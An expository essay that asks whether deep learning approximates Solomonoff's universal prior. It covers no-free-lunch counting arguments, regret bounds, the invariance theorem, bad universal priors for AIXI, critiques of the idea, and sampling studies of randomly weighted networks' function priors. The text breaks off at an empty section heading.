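# Deep learning as an approximation to a universal prior, and what this would mean for alignment

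## Inductive bias, simplicity and Solomonoff's universal prior

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to compute an output from an input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Many different settings of the weights fit the examples, and they can disagree on every other input, yet the setting that training finds usually gives good answers on new inputs too. Researchers call this generalisation and have no agreed explanation for it. One proposal is that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works as well as it does because it approximates an ideal predictor that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proposal also interests researchers in AI alignment,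 who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, because a theory of which hypotheses training favours might also explain which goals a trained system ends up with.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the puzzle its standard form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a version of Inception, an image-recognition network with 1,649,402 weights, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images it had never processed. They then replaced every training label with a random class and retrained the network the same way. It again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Neither run used the usual precautions against memorising,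 which are training on distorted copies of the images and penalising large weights. Adding both with the correct labels raised test accuracy only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Classical accounts explain generalisation by limits on what a learner can fit. If a learner fits the data but could not have fit noise, it has probably found something real in the data. Inception can fit noise, so bounds on its test error that depend only on what a network can fit are vacuous. Its success with the correct labels must depend on which of the many fitting functions training found.

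Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied how networks that memorise their training labels classify new images. They trained twenty convolutional networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, and another twenty on a single fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on correct labels largely agreed on the test images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, increasingly so as training made each network more confident. Attri and Guth take this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise. That seems too strong. Learners with a marked preference for simple functions would disagree in the same way, because random labels rule out every simple function and leave a vast number of complicated ones that differ little in simplicity. The result for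 the correct labels is more telling, because training led to similar answers from twenty different starting points even though an astronomical number of functions fit the data.

### Why every learner needs a bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the training data equally well. Any learner that does better than guessing must have one, which can be proved by counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) works through a small example, using functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number in the same range. Someone observes that an unknown function f has f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

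Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and the function can take any of 19 values at each, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Fixing f(0) at any one value, whether 0, 9 or another, leaves 15 inputs free and therefore 19¹⁵ functions, about 15 quintillion. A learner that treats all fitting functions alike therefore gives each possible value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, the same as before it had any data. More data would not help, because even after the learner has seen 18 of the 19 inputs, 19 functions still fit, one for each value at the last input. Theorists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

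Most people would nonetheless answer 0, on the strength of the function f₁(x) = x. But f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, passes through the same three points and gives f₂(0) = 9. The advice from statistical learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, since a small class is unlikely to fit the data by luck. f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members, but f₂ belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has just as many. Each class does well if its own function is the true one and badly if the other is. The second class looks rigged to suit the data, but judging that it is rigged and the straight lines are not is itself an inductive bias. Preferring polynomials of low degree does not work as a general rule either. It fails on f₃, the function that returns 0 for inputs below ten and 10 for the rest,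 even though f₃ is easy to describe in a sentence.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning the right bias from experience already requires a bias. If each past problem is treated as an observation and the next problem as a new input, the same count applies one level up. Their toy model of evolution starts with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function, with every function equally common. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that return the right output survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly, but when a new input arrives on the fourth day, only one in nineteen survives. The survivors would do better than chance on new inputs only if some functions had been more common than others in the first population.

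### Program length as the bias

Solomonoff's theory gives an initial preference for f₁ and f₃ over most of their rivals, and this preference is defined without reference to lines, polynomials or steps. The definition uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can simulate any other computer when given a program that begins with a suitable description of that computer. The theory fixes one such machine, U, as the reference machine. Choosing U is in effect choosing a programming language. U reads a program as a string of bits and writes its output one bit at a time, never erasing any.

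The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a program only needs to contain the pattern and the number of repetitions. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The definition also applies to functions. A program for f₁ copies its input, and a program for f₃ makes one comparison. For a typical function among the 19¹⁶ that fit the data, no program is much shorter than a table of the sixteen unseen values, which takes about 68 bits. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between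 the two machines, but that constant may be large.

The universal prior turns program length into probability. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The formula has a concrete reading. Toss a fair coin for each bit of the program and let U run the result. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the chance that a program typed at random prints something that starts with x. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 30-bit program about one part in 1.07 billion, roughly a million times less.

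Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction from this starting point. After the string x, it assigns probability M(xb)/M(x) to the next bit being b. Programs whose output conflicts with x drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff's own presentation was not fully rigorous, and that Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the theory its exact form around 1970.

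### What the prior guarantees

The theory's central result limits how much more log loss the universal prior can incur than any other predictor with a program. A predictor that gives probability q to the bit that comes next loses log₂(1/q) bits. This is zero if q was 1, one bit if q was a half, and larger the closer q was to 0. Over a sequence x, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the whole of x.

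Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, give them positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to at most one, and form the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

No term of the sum is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of predictor i. The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits more than predictor i. This excess is called regret. The bound holds for every sequence, however long, even if an adversary picks the bits.

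The universal prior is a mixture of this sort that includes every program. A predictor with a 10-bit program has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor. For a predictor with a 30-bit program, the limit is 30 bits. Over a sequence of a million bits, these limits come to 0.00001 and 0.00003 of a bit per symbol. If the 10-bit predictor is always right and always certain, Solomonoff induction loses at most 10 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of a half or less, so this can happen at most ten times. With a perfect 30-bit predictor, the limit is thirty times.

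Suppose the 10-bit predictor loses 500 bits over some sequence and the 30-bit predictor loses 400. The mixture's loss is then at most 510 bits by the first bound and at most 430 by the second, so the second bound is tighter. The shorter program starts with a 20-bit advantage in the prior, which the longer one cancels once its loss is 20 bits lower. Under the universal prior, a complicated hypothesis can always overtake a simpler one if it predicts well enough, but it needs one more bit of evidence for each extra bit of program.

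Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a companion result of Solomonoff's for data generated by a computable probability distribution μ. The expected squared differences between Solomonoff induction's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over infinitely many steps, total at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. This bound is about 6.9 for a 10-bit program and 20.8 for a 30-bit program. Because the total is finite, the expected squared error must approach zero.

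All of this is consistent with the counting argument. No program predicts well for most mathematically possible functions or sequences, and Solomonoff induction does no better on them than any other method. It is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as any predictor that someone could write as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues defend the bias on this basis, arguing that there is no reason to regret doing worse than a predictor no one could obtain.

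### Why nobody can run it exactly

Calculating M(x) requires knowing, for each of infinitely many programs, whether it ever prints x. No general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without printing anything more, a limit known as the halting problem. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg points out that estimates of the ratio can rise or fall, so a later estimate need not be closer to the truth than an earlier one.

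A cleverer algorithm would not remove the obstacle, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and appending a bit to which it gave a probability of a half or less. A computer can carry out this construction, so some program generates the sequence and predicts it without any loss. The original predictor loses at least one bit at each step, so its regret relative to that program grows without limit. The argument applies to every neural network that outputs predictions, because each one is a computable predictor.

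Even if deep learning approximates Solomonoff's prior, networks therefore cannot have all or nearly all of its guarantee, and anyone who proposes the approximation needs to explain what part of the guarantee remains. Grau-Moya and colleagues use one natural candidate, a computable version of M that limits the length of programs, the number of steps they can run and the length of their output. It approaches M as these limits rise.

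### Dominance, simplicity and expressive power

The derivation of the regret bound used only one fact about the prior, the inequality ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), which is called dominance. A prior is universal if it dominates every hypothesis in a very broad class, meaning that for each hypothesis, it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. For Solomonoff's prior, the class contains every computable probability distribution and somewhat more.

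A simplicity bias is a preference for hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure, and even a strong one can fall far short of dominance. For example, a predictor might mix all repeating patterns and give a pattern less weight the longer it is. A very short program can print the sequence with a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. That sequence never settles into repetition, so the predictor's total loss on it grows without limit, while the short program's total loss is zero. The predictor is therefore not universal, even though it strongly favours simple patterns.

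Sterkenburg notes that any computable choice of positive weights over the class yields the same family of universal priors, even if the weights have no obvious connection to short programs. He concludes that the provable guarantees come from dominance and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The weights must shrink towards zero for infinitely many hypotheses to share a total of one, but any finite set of long programs can still receive the largest weights. Both Sterkenburg and Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior counts as a simplicity bias if the measure of simplicity can be chosen afterwards, because one can always devise a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes likely. A finding that networks are "biased towards simplicity" is therefore informative only if the measure of simplicity is defined independently of the networks.

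Dominance is too easy to satisfy on a finite set of hypotheses. In the 19-element example, even the uniform prior, which learns nothing, gives each function a fixed positive probability of 19⁻¹⁹. Its regret against a predictor that already has the right function is 80.7 bits over the whole table, which is exactly the number of bits needed to write the table out. In a small experiment, therefore, the size of the constants matters, and so does whether functions with short programs get regrets close to the length of those programs or close to the length of the full table.

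Universal approximation is a different idea from a universal prior. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network, with suitable weights, can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for finite data, in which a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network. Such theorems establish which functions a network can represent, but not which of them it will favour. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that histograms have the same property, and histograms are not known for generalising well. They also cite proofs that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computation if they may write out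 intermediate steps, but these proofs are also only about what a network can represent.

### Three claims under one name

People who describe deep learning as approximate Solomonoff induction may have any of three claims in mind.

A network's function prior is the probability that it computes each possible function when all its weights are drawn at random, before any training. Some functions turn up far more often than others, and the function-prior claim is that this distribution resembles a universal prior. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used 100 million random draws to measure function priors on small Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They found a bias towards functions with short compressed descriptions, but its strength depended on the spread of the random weights. With a wide enough spread, most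 of the probability fell on complex functions. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it includes the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

The training claim is that, among the solutions that fit the data, training selects those with short programs. The program here is the one the trained network implements.

The in-context claim is that a trained transformer, with its weights fixed, predicts the next part of a sequence roughly as Solomonoff induction would. Here the short programs are possible explanations of the sequence being read, and the network's own program may be of any length. This claim is easy to confuse with claims about how training changes the weights. For instance, a short survey in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) lists two experiments under one heading. One tests how well transformers predict the output of random programs, which bears on the in-context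 claim. The other tests which examples most improve a language model when its weights are trained further, so it bears on training instead.

Even if the function-prior claim is true, training might not follow that prior. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and it may settle in regions that random draws would almost never reach. The volume hypothesis would connect the two claims. It is the conjecture that well-generalising solutions take up far more of the space of weights than poor ones, so that almost any method of finding a fit will land on them. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, tested this mathematically by comparing gradient descent with a method they call Guess & Check, which draws random weights until some draw fits the data. For matrix factorisation,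 a simplified stand-in for a neural network, they prove that Guess & Check generalises better as depth increases, and they find a stark contrast when width increases instead. They regard the question as open for networks that are both wide and deep. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how training and test accuracy are related across the possible weights of binary networks, another simplified type. Gradient training generalised better than random sampling, by a margin that generally shrank as the training set grew. On this evidence, the function prior may explain much of what training finds when data are plentiful and less when they are scarce.

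The training claim could likewise be true without the function-prior claim, because the training method can introduce its own bias. Zhang and colleagues give an example from linear models, where gradient descent always ends at a solution whose weights are small overall, regardless of what random draws would have produced. Training might similarly favour short programs in deep networks even when most random settings of the weights compute something complicated, as with Mingard and colleagues' widely spread weights.

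For the in-context claim, the bias can come from the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Log loss is lowest when a network's predictions match the frequencies in its training data, and these frequencies follow a capped version of M. Given unlimited data and enough capacity, any learner that minimises the loss will therefore predict as Solomonoff induction would under those caps. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the network's own inductive bias matters less under such assumptions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) relaxes the ideal slightly by proving that a predictor keeps a finite bound if its average log loss is within a fixed margin of the best possible. Real training sets are finite, however, and Ebtekar and colleagues object that even samples from Solomonoff's prior do not determine how a network behaves on unseen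 sequences, so the data alone cannot explain good predictions there. In practice, the in-context claim may therefore depend on some helpful bias in the network or its training, though this bias need not be anything like universal.

The first two claims also don't imply the third. Suppose we train a transformer only on records of fair coin tosses. The shortest program that captures them gives each symbol a probability of one half, regardless of what came before. A training process that found this program would fully confirm the training claim, whatever the function prior was like. But the resulting network, given the pattern 01 repeated a hundred times, would still assign probability one half to 0 as the next symbol.

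## Is there one privileged measure of simplicity?

Program length in Solomonoff's theory depends on the reference machine, so a claim that networks favour short programs means little until someone names the machine or shows that the choice hardly matters. The standard argument that it hardly matters is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

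### The invariance theorem and its limit

The theorem, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) proves in outline, concerns any two universal machines U and V. There is a constant C(U, V) such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C(U, V).

The proof uses a translator, a string t that makes U behave like V. Such a string exists because U is universal. Putting t in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of t. The same argument works in the other direction, and C(U, V) is the length of the longer translator.

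If two people fix their machines in advance, their disagreement about complexity per symbol shrinks toward zero as the data gets longer. With translators of 1,000 bits, they differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol on a million-bit string. Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same on any of them.

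Sterkenburg points out that the theorem gives no guarantee if the machine is chosen after the string. For example, we can build a machine V from an ordinary machine U and the odd cubic f₂ from the 19-element example, which agrees with f₁(x) = x at all three observed points. If a program starts with 1, V prints the table of f₂ and ignores the rest. If it starts with 0, V runs U on the remaining bits. V can run any of U's programs with one extra bit, so it is universal, yet f₂ now has a one-bit program. If f₁ needs 10 bits on U, it needs 11 on V, and f₂ starts out 1,024 times as probable. After the three observations, a learner that uses V predicts f(0) = 9. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the same trick, and also a machine built to print a row of n zeros less often than any other string of that length, which makes the row of zeros the most complex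 of those strings by that machine's measure.

V does little lasting harm. Half of all random programs for V start with 0, so its learner's loss never exceeds that of U's learner by more than one bit, and the single observation f(0) = 0 eliminates f₂. A longer prefix does more harm. Suppose a machine runs U only after one particular 100-bit prefix, and otherwise uses its program's bits to fill in the table at random. Writing out the whole table takes 80.7 bits. Even if every value so far matches f₁, the random tables give those values a probability of at least 2^(−80.7), while U contributes at most 2^(−100). After seeing 18 of the 19 values, the learner still gives each possible last value a probability of almost exactly 1/19, even though its prior is universal in the full technical sense.

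Whether the choice of machine matters thus depends on the size of the constant relative to the data. The labels of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images take about 166,000 bits to write out. A difference of a few hundred bits between machines would be negligible there, but one of tens of thousands could be a large fraction of what there is to learn. Kolmogorov's supposition doesn't settle the matter, because no one can say which machines are reasonable.

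Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tested whether a measure of simplicity could be singled out without first choosing a universal computer. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so he studied a random process in which universal computers keep emulating one another. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each computer would rank them without anyone having to choose. Müller proved that it never settles, and his physical interpretation of the failure suggests to him that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of computer, but someone still has to choose the subclass.

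### Bad universal priors

A poor choice of machine adds only a bounded number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can harm an agent far more, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which puts a universal prior on environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

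Take any policy π that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the usual universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and pays zero forever once the agent deviates. They then build a new prior,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The new prior is universal, because it contains ξ with a positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can shift the balance between them. ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, hence less than ε on average. The agent therefore sticks to π whenever it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, any policy that promises over one per cent of the maximum reward will hold it. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

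Leike and Hutter calculate that the rigged machine behind such a prior can simulate the ordinary machine with at most 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and ε, which are short if π is simple. Requiring short translators in both directions would therefore not exclude the rigged machine. Leike and Hutter add that any such requirement only moves the choice to the machine used to measure the translators.

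Leike and Hutter also build an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only its first m steps. Its machine uses m random bits from the start of the program to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The agent's actions then don't affect its expected reward, so every policy is optimal. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter consider both constructions unnatural.

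The problem arises because AIXI's actions affect what it observes, and it never takes the actions that would produce evidence against ν. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat of lower rewards later has no effect and it predicts well. A network trained on a fixed dataset is less vulnerable to this problem than AIXI because its predictions don't affect which example it sees next. An invariance argument that is adequate for such a network may fail for a system that gathers its own data.

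### Sterkenburg's critique

Sterkenburg argues that even agreeing on a machine would not solve the theory's problem, because no universal prediction method exists. He starts from two conditions in Putnam's work. A universal predictor should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to run it. Putnam's diagonal argument constructs a sequence by always appending a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. This proves that no predictor meets both conditions.

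We can carry out the construction by hand against Laplace's rule, which sets the probability that the next bit is 1 to (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). The rule starts at 1/2, so we write 0. It now gives a 1 the probability 1/3, so we write 1. That brings the rule back to 1/2, so we write 0 again. Continuing this way produces 010101…, one of the simplest patterns, yet Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Adding a program for alternating bits to the predictor lets it predict this sequence. But a computer can still run the enlarged predictor, so the same construction produces another sequence that it fails to predict.

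Levin's framework avoids the argument by admitting a wider class of predictors. The class includes programs that may stop producing output, and a computer need only be able to approximate each predictor's probabilities from below, with estimates that never decrease. Anyone who tries the diagonal construction on the whole class may wait forever for the probability that determines the next bit. Some members of the class, including Solomonoff's M, dominate all the others.

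Sterkenburg then shows that the diagonal argument applies again when M is used to make predictions. Suppose a computer could approximate from below the probability that M gives to each next bit. A procedure could then write ones until the estimate for another 1 passes a half, which must happen eventually because M learns any computable sequence that continues with ones forever. The procedure then writes a 0, goes back to writing ones, and repeats. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives a probability below a half to each of its infinitely many zeros, so M fails to learn it. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence, so no computer can approximate M's predictions from below. Anyone who uses M in practice has to stop at some estimate, and needs a computable rule for when to stop in order to have a method to follow. The result is then a computable predictor,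 which by Putnam's original argument fails to learn some computable sequence.

To support his point that the guarantees come from dominance and not from brevity, Sterkenburg cites a theorem about generating programs by flipping a biased coin. Across all suitable machines, the biased coin gives exactly the same set of universal priors as a fair one, with the same guarantees, even though it can give a longer program far more weight than a shorter one. For example, if the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of a hundred ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

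Sterkenburg's most damaging point for deep learning is that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of M, given a suitable choice of universal machine and limits on program length and running time. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction is then true of every network, including one that only memorises. He also takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of the theory respond to the problem of incomputability by saying that it can be approximated, and to the problem of choosing a machine by saying that predictors based on different machines agree in the long run. But two approximations need not agree in the long run, so the defenders cannot use both answers together.

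Sterkenburg concludes that researchers should identify the assumptions built into networks and ask which kinds of data suit them. That is sound advice, but his charge of emptiness applies only to people who choose the machine after seeing the predictor. If someone names a machine and its limits in advance and claims that a network's regret against each program stays close to that program's length, measurements could refute the claim. It would be a claim about simplicity on that machine rather than simplicity in general, and it would need separate evidence that the machine suits real data.

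### Why a good record cannot settle the choice

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success cannot ultimately justify a bias, because the no-free-lunch count also applies to learning a bias. Suppose a learner has completely learned the functions in a thousand problems from the 19-element family, and every one was a straight line. The next problem has 19¹⁹ possible functions, about 2 × 10²⁴, and each appears in the same number of possible continuations, so the thousand successes alone give no reason to expect another straight line.

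Goldblum and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that neural networks generalise broadly because real datasets and networks share a bias toward low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what that complexity is relative to, and object that an argument from empirical success leads back to the same count. Their objection defeats the argument as a justification of induction, but is much weaker against it as an explanation. A scientist who already trusts ordinary induction can find that a network's bias fits the structure of photographs and use this to explain why the network classifies photographs well. The scientist still has to describe the bias independently of its success.

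### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a pointer to something can be, given what the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full. A learner with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, one with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and one who has memorised the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call all the information a learner has the learner's information vantage point.

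Formally, they give the reference machine U an extra read-only tape with contents q. Then M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q prints something that begins with x. To use anything that is easy to find on the tape, a program needs to include only a short address. If q contains an interpreter for another programming language, programs in that language are only slightly longer than they would be on their own machine, which reduces the dependence on U. Filling the tape indiscriminately does not help, because if it held every possible book, the address of a particular book would be about as long as its text.

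Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p. Write Loss^q(x) for the log loss of M^q on x, and Loss^(p,q)(x) for the log loss of the same kind of predictor when p is on its tape as well. The difference,

I^q(p : x) = Loss^q(x) − Loss^(p,q)(x),

measures how much information p contains about x beyond what q already supplies. The theorem is that, for every sequence x,

Loss^q(x) − (the rival's loss on x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c,

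where c depends only on U. The proof is short. With p on its tape, Solomonoff's predictor can run the rival's code, so by dominance it does at most a constant worse than the rival. Adding q to the tape costs at most another constant. The rival's lead over M^q is therefore no more than what M^q would gain by reading p, up to a constant, and that gain is I^q(p : x) by definition.

Suppose x is a record of a million coin tosses and the rival's code contains a copy of it. The rival's loss is then zero, and M^q's is about a million bits. Theorem 3 allows this gap because p holds about a million bits of information about x. If p instead contains a billion random bits unrelated to x, the lead Theorem 3 permits is close to zero, whereas the older bound, based on the length of the rival's program, would permit a lead of a billion bits.

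A companion theorem limits how far a designed rival can be expected to beat M^q. If a design procedure of r bits, with access to q and random numbers, produces the code p, then on average p contains at most about r bits of extra information about x. The chance that p exceeds this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. So an engineer with a 1,000-bit idea can expect to beat M^q by at most roughly 1,000 bits, however long the computer searches.

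This answers the regress about past success without assuming that the world is simple. If M^q predicts badly, no predictor that the learner could have reached from the information it had would have done much better. The answer also makes the choice of machine less arbitrary. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a finite q can be absorbed into the machine, which leaves ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different reference machine. The choice is therefore as free mathematically as it was before, but the information available to a given person or program is largely a matter of fact. However, there is no longer one privileged measure of simplicity, because learners with different information have different measures.

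The reply does not answer Sterkenburg's objection about computability. M^q is no easier to compute than M, so the guarantee holds for a predictor with unlimited time. The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving 0 and 1 each a probability near a half. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q's best guess is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, though neither rule contains any information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the sequence is unnatural because constructing it requires M^q itself. They leave a bound for other kinds of loss to future work.

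### What information an untrained network starts with

Theorem 3 limits how far a network can outperform M^q, but even a network that guesses at random satisfies that limit. The function-prior, training and in-context claims all need the opposite bound, on how far networks fall short of M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence for such a bound as preliminary.

Any such bound must also specify q. For a trained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could include the training data or the weights. For an untrained network, they suggest only that common computing primitives might inform the vantage point. The random starting weights contribute almost nothing, for the same reason as the billion random bits above. Any useful information must be in the code that defines the architecture, the weight distribution and the training method, which people refined through years of trials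 on real data. If that code takes up 10 kilobytes, it can hold at most about 80,000 bits of information about any dataset. That is negligible compared with a language model's training text but nearly half the bits needed to write out CIFAR10's labels. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of the transformer's design is historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

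Putting that code into q would make the function-prior claim nearly trivial. Given the code, a computer can calculate how likely a randomly weighted network is to compute each function, at least for small functions, and can assign short descriptions to the likely ones. A function that turns up once in a million draws then needs a description of only about 20 bits plus a constant. Every architecture would favour functions that are simple relative to its own code, whether or not it generalised. The claim has content only if q excludes the network and uses primitives chosen without reference to it, such as logic gates or the instructions of an ordinary programming language.

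## What functions do randomly weighted networks favour?

The function-prior claim is about untrained networks, so researchers can test it by drawing weights at random and recording what function the network computes. The approach goes back to Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their parameter-function map sends each setting θ of the weights to the function f_θ that the network computes with them. Some functions come from far more settings than others. The function prior P(f) is the probability that f_θ = f when we draw θ from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve around zero for each weight.

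Even a network with only two weights, a and w, favours some functions over others. Suppose it computes f(x) = a·w·x, and each weight is drawn independently and uniformly from −1, 0 and 1. Of the nine equally likely settings, five contain a zero and give f(x) = 0 for every x, two give f(x) = x, and two give f(x) = −x. The constant function is the most likely because when one weight is zero, the other has no effect. Larger networks have much more redundancy of this kind.

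### Sampling Boolean functions

A Boolean function of seven inputs is a table with 2⁷ = 128 rows and an output of 0 or 1 in each, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of drawing the same function twice in a hundred million draws, which contain about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues made their hundred million draws with a ten-layer network with 40 neurons in each hidden layer. They ranked the functions by how often each appeared and compared the frequencies with the curve 1/(88.7 × rank), where 88.7 makes the probabilities of all 2¹²⁸ functions add up to one. On that curve, the most common function would appear in 1.1% of draws, or more than a million times, the thousandth most common about 1,100 times, and the millionth about once. Mingard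 reports in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), that the function priors of neural networks generally follow a curve of this shape.

To find out whether the common functions are simple, Mingard and colleagues wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and applied a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. These methods go through a string and replace stretches that have occurred before with references to the earlier occurrence, so a string with many repeats gets a low value. A computer can always calculate this value, which it cannot do for Kolmogorov complexity. Writing K̃(f) for it, the measured probabilities obey

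P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by the same factor.

The form of this bound comes from an argument about true Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a short program can compute the map from weights to functions. The same program, slightly extended, can list all functions in order of probability. At most 1/p functions can have a probability of p or more, so a function's place in the list takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to write down. The place and the program together describe f, which means that

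K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and hence P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c is roughly the length of the program for the map. A function that turns up often must have a short description.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that such an argument does not prove that any map is biased. It only determines what form a bias must take if there is one. Consider a "network" whose 128 weights are the 128 entries of the table. A very short program computes this map, yet random weights give every function a probability of exactly 2⁻¹²⁸. The bound still holds because it only limits how common complex functions can be, so simple functions can also be rare.

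A universal prior must satisfy the opposite inequality, because dominance requires every function with a short program to have a probability of at least about 2^(−K(f)). The function-prior claim therefore needs evidence that networks give no such function a probability far below this bound, and a plot of probability falling with complexity does not show this.

### Ordered and chaotic weights

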